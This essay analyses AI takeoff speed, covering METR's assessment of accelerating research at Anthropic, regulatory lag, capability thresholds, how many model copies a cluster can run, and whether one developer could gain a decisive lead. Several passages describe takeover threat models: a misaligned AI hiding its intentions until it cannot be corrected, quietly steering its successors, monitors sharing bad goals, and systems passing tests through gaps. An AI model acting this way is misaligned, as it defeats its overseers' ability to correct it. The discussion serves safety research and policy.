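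Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

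The doubling is less secure than the headline suggests. The tasks are limited to those a computer or a language model can grade, and the benchmarks are close to saturated. METR's time horizons, which cover public models from several developers, show at most a much smaller speed-up. In its January revision, they doubled about every 4.3 months for models released since 2023, compared with 3.6 months in its November estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because they found more than they expected, their findings deserve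 a little extra credence.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through training compute and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress sped up. If algorithms had supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, they must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her guess to about ten times because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at around twelve times.

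Cotra's calculation assumes a σ of 1. If σ is 0.67, labour would have to speed up by a factor of 14 to 42 for algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for problems getting harder. The staff's figure of twelve falls between the two sets of results, but it is too informal to show which is right. Either way, experiments have already limited much of the benefit of faster labour. If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace at which models improve.

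Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is significant, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. But a single year at double speed isn't enough to determine r, because a large one-off gain from automation and the early stages of an explosion would both look the same over that period. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also far too wide to show whether the pace was still rising within the year.

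### Why most loops stay small

AI Impacts objects more generally to the idea of an intelligence explosion, on the grounds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate what happens in the world. Felten's example is a savings account paying 1% interest. Computers have also helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing a runaway acceleration of Moore's law.

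This is a good reason to start out sceptical, but the chip-design loop may have stayed small because only part of the work was automated. A tool that does a fifth of the work can't make the whole job more than 1.25 times as fast, however good it gets, because people still have to do the rest. AI research is different if AI can take over nearly all of the work, but it has not yet done so at Anthropic. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers there described "signs of life".

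While research is only partly automated, AI's share of the work also has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate. If AI's share stayed at its current level and compute kept to its trend, progress at Anthropic would gradually slow towards its earlier pace.

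## What a smooth trend does and does not rule out

AI ability could follow a curve without jumps even if AI research sped up several times over. Every dangerous system would then come after a slightly weaker but otherwise similar one. For example, a model that tried to deceive its testers and did it badly would come before one that did it skilfully. A developer that gave each new model the same opportunities to deceive could see the results improve from hopeless to passable, and slow down development. Forecasts would also have some value, because the next system would land near the trend line. No project would leap past all the others in one step.

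In 2019 Barnett based a strategy on this. He considered an AI system that hides its intentions while people can still correct it and acts on them once they can't. If such a system could suddenly become far more competent than anything else, its makers would have to get its goals right the first time. In a continuous takeoff, he thought, people could mostly shut down misbehaving systems as they appeared, because each would be only slightly better than earlier systems, including those monitoring it. A failure would look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's, than a sudden conquest. He concluded that researchers should focus on problems that people can't fix as they come up.

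One reader answered that a system too weak to win has no reason to rebel yet. It could behave well, subtly push its successors towards similar goals, and wait. If the usual training methods produce bad goals, most AI systems will eventually have them, including the ones doing the monitoring. Barnett replied that other rebellions would fail before any succeeded, and developers would learn from the failures. He would count a system that could hide its intentions indefinitely as having already succeeded. That definition is reasonable, but his strategy still depends on the early failures being visible. A smooth rise in ability makes visible failures more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

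Risk can also build up across many systems, even if everyone knows that they are misaligned (their goals differ from what their makers intended). Misaligned systems that are too weak to take over still mostly follow instructions, so companies profit from using them, and each additional one raises the total risk only a little. At some point that is hard to predict, the systems together have enough power to take control, and a cascade of failures follows. Doubling makes this worse. If misaligned systems do 1% of the world's work and their share doubles every year, they do 32% after five years and 64% after six.

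Another objection was that finding a fault is easier than fixing it. A careful team might keep patching systems that fail its tests until one passes by exploiting a gap in the tests. Barnett did not recommend waiting for failures as a safety standard. His argument is better read as a claim that continuity gives developers several attempts, and the value of those attempts depends on how much people can do between them.

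### The same warnings in a tenth of the time

Barnett thought that the time from AGI to superintelligence mattered less than whether one project would break away from the trend. That view is sensible for some technical work. If developers use each model to check the next, the gap in ability between the two matters most, and it could be as small in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. But laws and public institutions take months or years to change, however small the gap between models is.

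Suppose AI crosses the human range in ten systems, each twice as capable as the last. They could appear over twenty years, with one every two years, or over two years, with one about every ten weeks. Suppose also that the first system causes a serious accident, and that a government needs 18 months to investigate it, write a rule and start enforcing it.

| | Ten systems in 20 years | Ten systems in two years |
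|---|---|---|
| Time between systems | 24 months | 2.4 months |
| Newest system when the rule takes effect | The first | The eighth |
| Its capability relative to the system that caused the accident | The same | 128 times |
| Rules the government can complete, one after another, before the tenth system | 12 | 1 |

Both worlds have the same ten warnings and the same curve, but on different timescales. In the faster one, hardly anyone still uses a system by the time the government regulates it.

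Eighteen months is optimistic for a major law. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, more than three years later, which is longer than the entire faster crossing. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would grow 32-fold even in 18 months. Davidson's central estimate is that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, which would leave time for two rules that took 18 months each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

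Governments can save time by agreeing in advance what they will do when AI reaches a stated level, and a smooth trend helps them choose the level. But they may not act on a warning even when they get one. One participant in these debates noted that the world was plainly alarmed by Covid, yet politicians never discussed many of the measures that people who worry about catastrophes would have taken immediately.

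*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for starting takeoff earlier if that makes it last longer, because safety research and regulation achieve more once powerful systems exist to study. One reader guessed that a pause in AI development gains six months now but loses about three months during takeoff. Another guessed that a month during takeoff is worth ten beforehand for alignment research. Together, these guesses imply that pausing loses about five times as much useful time as it gains, but neither rests on a measurement. A third reader objected that developers can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

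Smooth progress inside a laboratory can also look like a jump to everyone else. If a developer kept improving its models at the recent pace but released none for a year, its next public model would have a time horizon about ten times as long as its last. A temporary ban on larger training runs could have a similar effect. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year during a two-year ban, nearly seven times as much computing power would be available at the end of the ban as at the start.

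### Thresholds

Gradual improvement can have sudden effects when the benefit depends on reaching a certain level. If boats improve a little every year, there is still a first year in which one can reach the next island. AI's economic value, or its ability to take over the world, could increase suddenly in the same way.

AI Impacts replies that investment tends to smooth out such payoffs. Suppose guns that fire at just over 500 metres per second are a hundred times as useful as guns just below that speed, and today's guns fire at only 100 metres per second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach the threshold early. Their first customers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money barely rises even though muzzle speed jumps. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram but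 not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument seems convincing for thresholds that somebody foresees and will pay to reach. It is weaker for dangerous abilities, such as outwitting a monitoring system, because no customer will pay extra to reach them early. High prices may also not last long in AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, if the first system past some threshold cost a hundred times as much as its predecessor, that premium would disappear in about 22 months, and investment would have turned a jump in value into a steep rise.

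Competition with human workers could be an unusually important threshold, because an AI system slightly worse than the available people may be worth little to an employer, while one slightly better could take over the work. AI Impacts responds that there is no single threshold, since people vary too much in skill and AI will be better than a given person at some tasks and worse at others. The early evidence fits this response. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults and reported in August 2026 that one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. But none of the six models that Hong tested on real work met the standard expected of an employee.

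Because people differ in skill, AI would overtake them at different times, but the length of the transition still depends on the pace of progress. The middle two-thirds of a profession spans about two standard deviations of skill. On Greenblatt's rough guess for software engineers, AI at the recent pace gains 2.3 standard deviations a year and would cross that span in about ten months. If effective compute doubled only every 24 months and each tenfold increase added 1.2 standard deviations, crossing it would take 11 years. AI Impacts says it would reconsider its reply if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some important ability. But if AI crossed a wide range in ten months, that would be just as hard for workers as a narrow range.

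Uneven abilities can also cause sudden change. A self-driving car can't replace a driver until it is safe in all circumstances, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve abruptly when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people usually adopt a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers did with computer navigation. It admits that this isn't always possible, for example because a human driver can't use the very fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

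### How many copies a training cluster could run

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it. *Counting AGIs* describes Davidson's calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the cluster performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Language models write in tokens, fragments of about three-quarters of a word, and generating each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. With 500 billion parameters, GPT-4 would need 10¹² FLOP per token. The cluster could therefore produce three million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

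The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one, so

copies = 3 × (tokens in the training text) / (tokens one copy writes in the time training took)

Davidson's figures correspond to a training text of ten trillion tokens. At ten tokens a second, one copy writes about 100 million tokens in 115 days, and the formula again gives 300,000. The number is large because the training text is far longer than what one copy could write in that time.

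The same method gives a figure for the newer cluster that trained Grok 4. That training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it took 100 days, a common length for such runs, the cluster performed about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Davidson assumed 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which here implies a model with two trillion parameters, and the cluster could run about 1.4 million copies of it. A model that uses fewer parameters per token needs less compute to run. With 300 billion, the top of the range that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives for GPT-5, the cluster could run nearly ten million copies.

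The amount of work those copies could do is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, which Epoch AI converts to 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day. But on METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and eight million tokens to do what would take a person a working day. Running around the clock, 1.4 million copies would write about 1.2 trillion tokens a day. That is five million days of human work at 240,000 tokens each, but only 150,000 at eight million tokens each. The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at writing text as at training, when they are often much less efficient. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was seven million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do.

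The number of agents is much larger when the calculation covers the whole industry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from the supply of memory chips, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, though delays in building data centres could hold back some of this capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that one leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its compute.

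AI Impacts thinks it is a mistake to expect a discontinuity just because copying a new model could suddenly create a workforce of millions. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers overnight, and the world hardly changes, because those computers already had a slightly worse one. In the same way, a million copies of a new model would replace about a million copies of the previous one. AI Impacts concludes that copying can only amplify a jump that has some other cause.

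That is right about overall capability, but it is less reassuring for any job that the previous model couldn't do well enough to be useful. In such a job, the new copies replace people or do work that nobody was doing, so the supply of digital workers can go from almost none to a million as soon as the developer reassigns its chips. Copying therefore makes capability thresholds more important. The change would be less abrupt if the first model good enough for the job had to reason at great length. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute, the cluster could run 14,000 copies instead of 1.4 million. Many kinds of work are also hard to divide among so many workers, and Epoch AI thinks this could hold back even fully automated research.

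### Large leads without a leap

AI Impacts lists a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for one group to take over the world, among the outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity. Barnett disagreed, citing the rifle, which improved a little every decade without any surprising leap. Western European countries that could afford to manufacture rifles still had an enormous advantage over those that couldn't, and used their industrial technology to conquer much of the world.

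In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued that even a modest lead could become decisive in a fast but continuous takeoff. His first example was the Industrial Revolution, when iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He claimed that several times since then, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should give as large an advantage as those 30 years did, and if it makes progress 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. For example, the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies in the Manhattan Project.

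His plan was for the leader to use everyone else's published ideas and keep its own secret. Christiano objected that a project also needs other people's private inventions and physical capital, has to trade to get them, and would fall behind if it sold nothing. Another reader suggested that a company could sell access to its AI while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine.

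Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he wrote that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world discovers 100 important ideas a year, and one project is three years ahead because it has 300 ideas that nobody else has. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the others can find 300 ideas in less than four months. By his historical comparison, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas to dominate the world, or 30 years' worth at the old pace.

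Whether the leading project gains a large lead in ideas depends on how much of its progress it makes alone. Kokotajlo compares the case where everyone keeps everything secret to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. In the example, the project would remain three years ahead, but that lead would now amount to 3,000 ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead in ideas grows slightly, while the lead in time shrinks sharply.

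Kokotajlo still thought that a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through AI-assisted lobbying.

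Current figures don't show any developer far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. That was under a tenth of the world's AI compute, but 28% of the total for the five leading developers that Epoch AI covers. If most of the relevant research takes place at those five, a 28% share is uncomfortably close to Kokotajlo's 30%, although compute is a crude measure of research and about half of OpenAI's went to serving customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. Such comparisons can miss unreleased models.

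A constant lead in time also means a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the same lag applied to time horizons, a doubling every seven months would make the leader's horizon about 1.9 times as long as the follower's. A doubling every 3.6 months would make it 3.5 times as long, and a doubling every month would make it 90 times as long.
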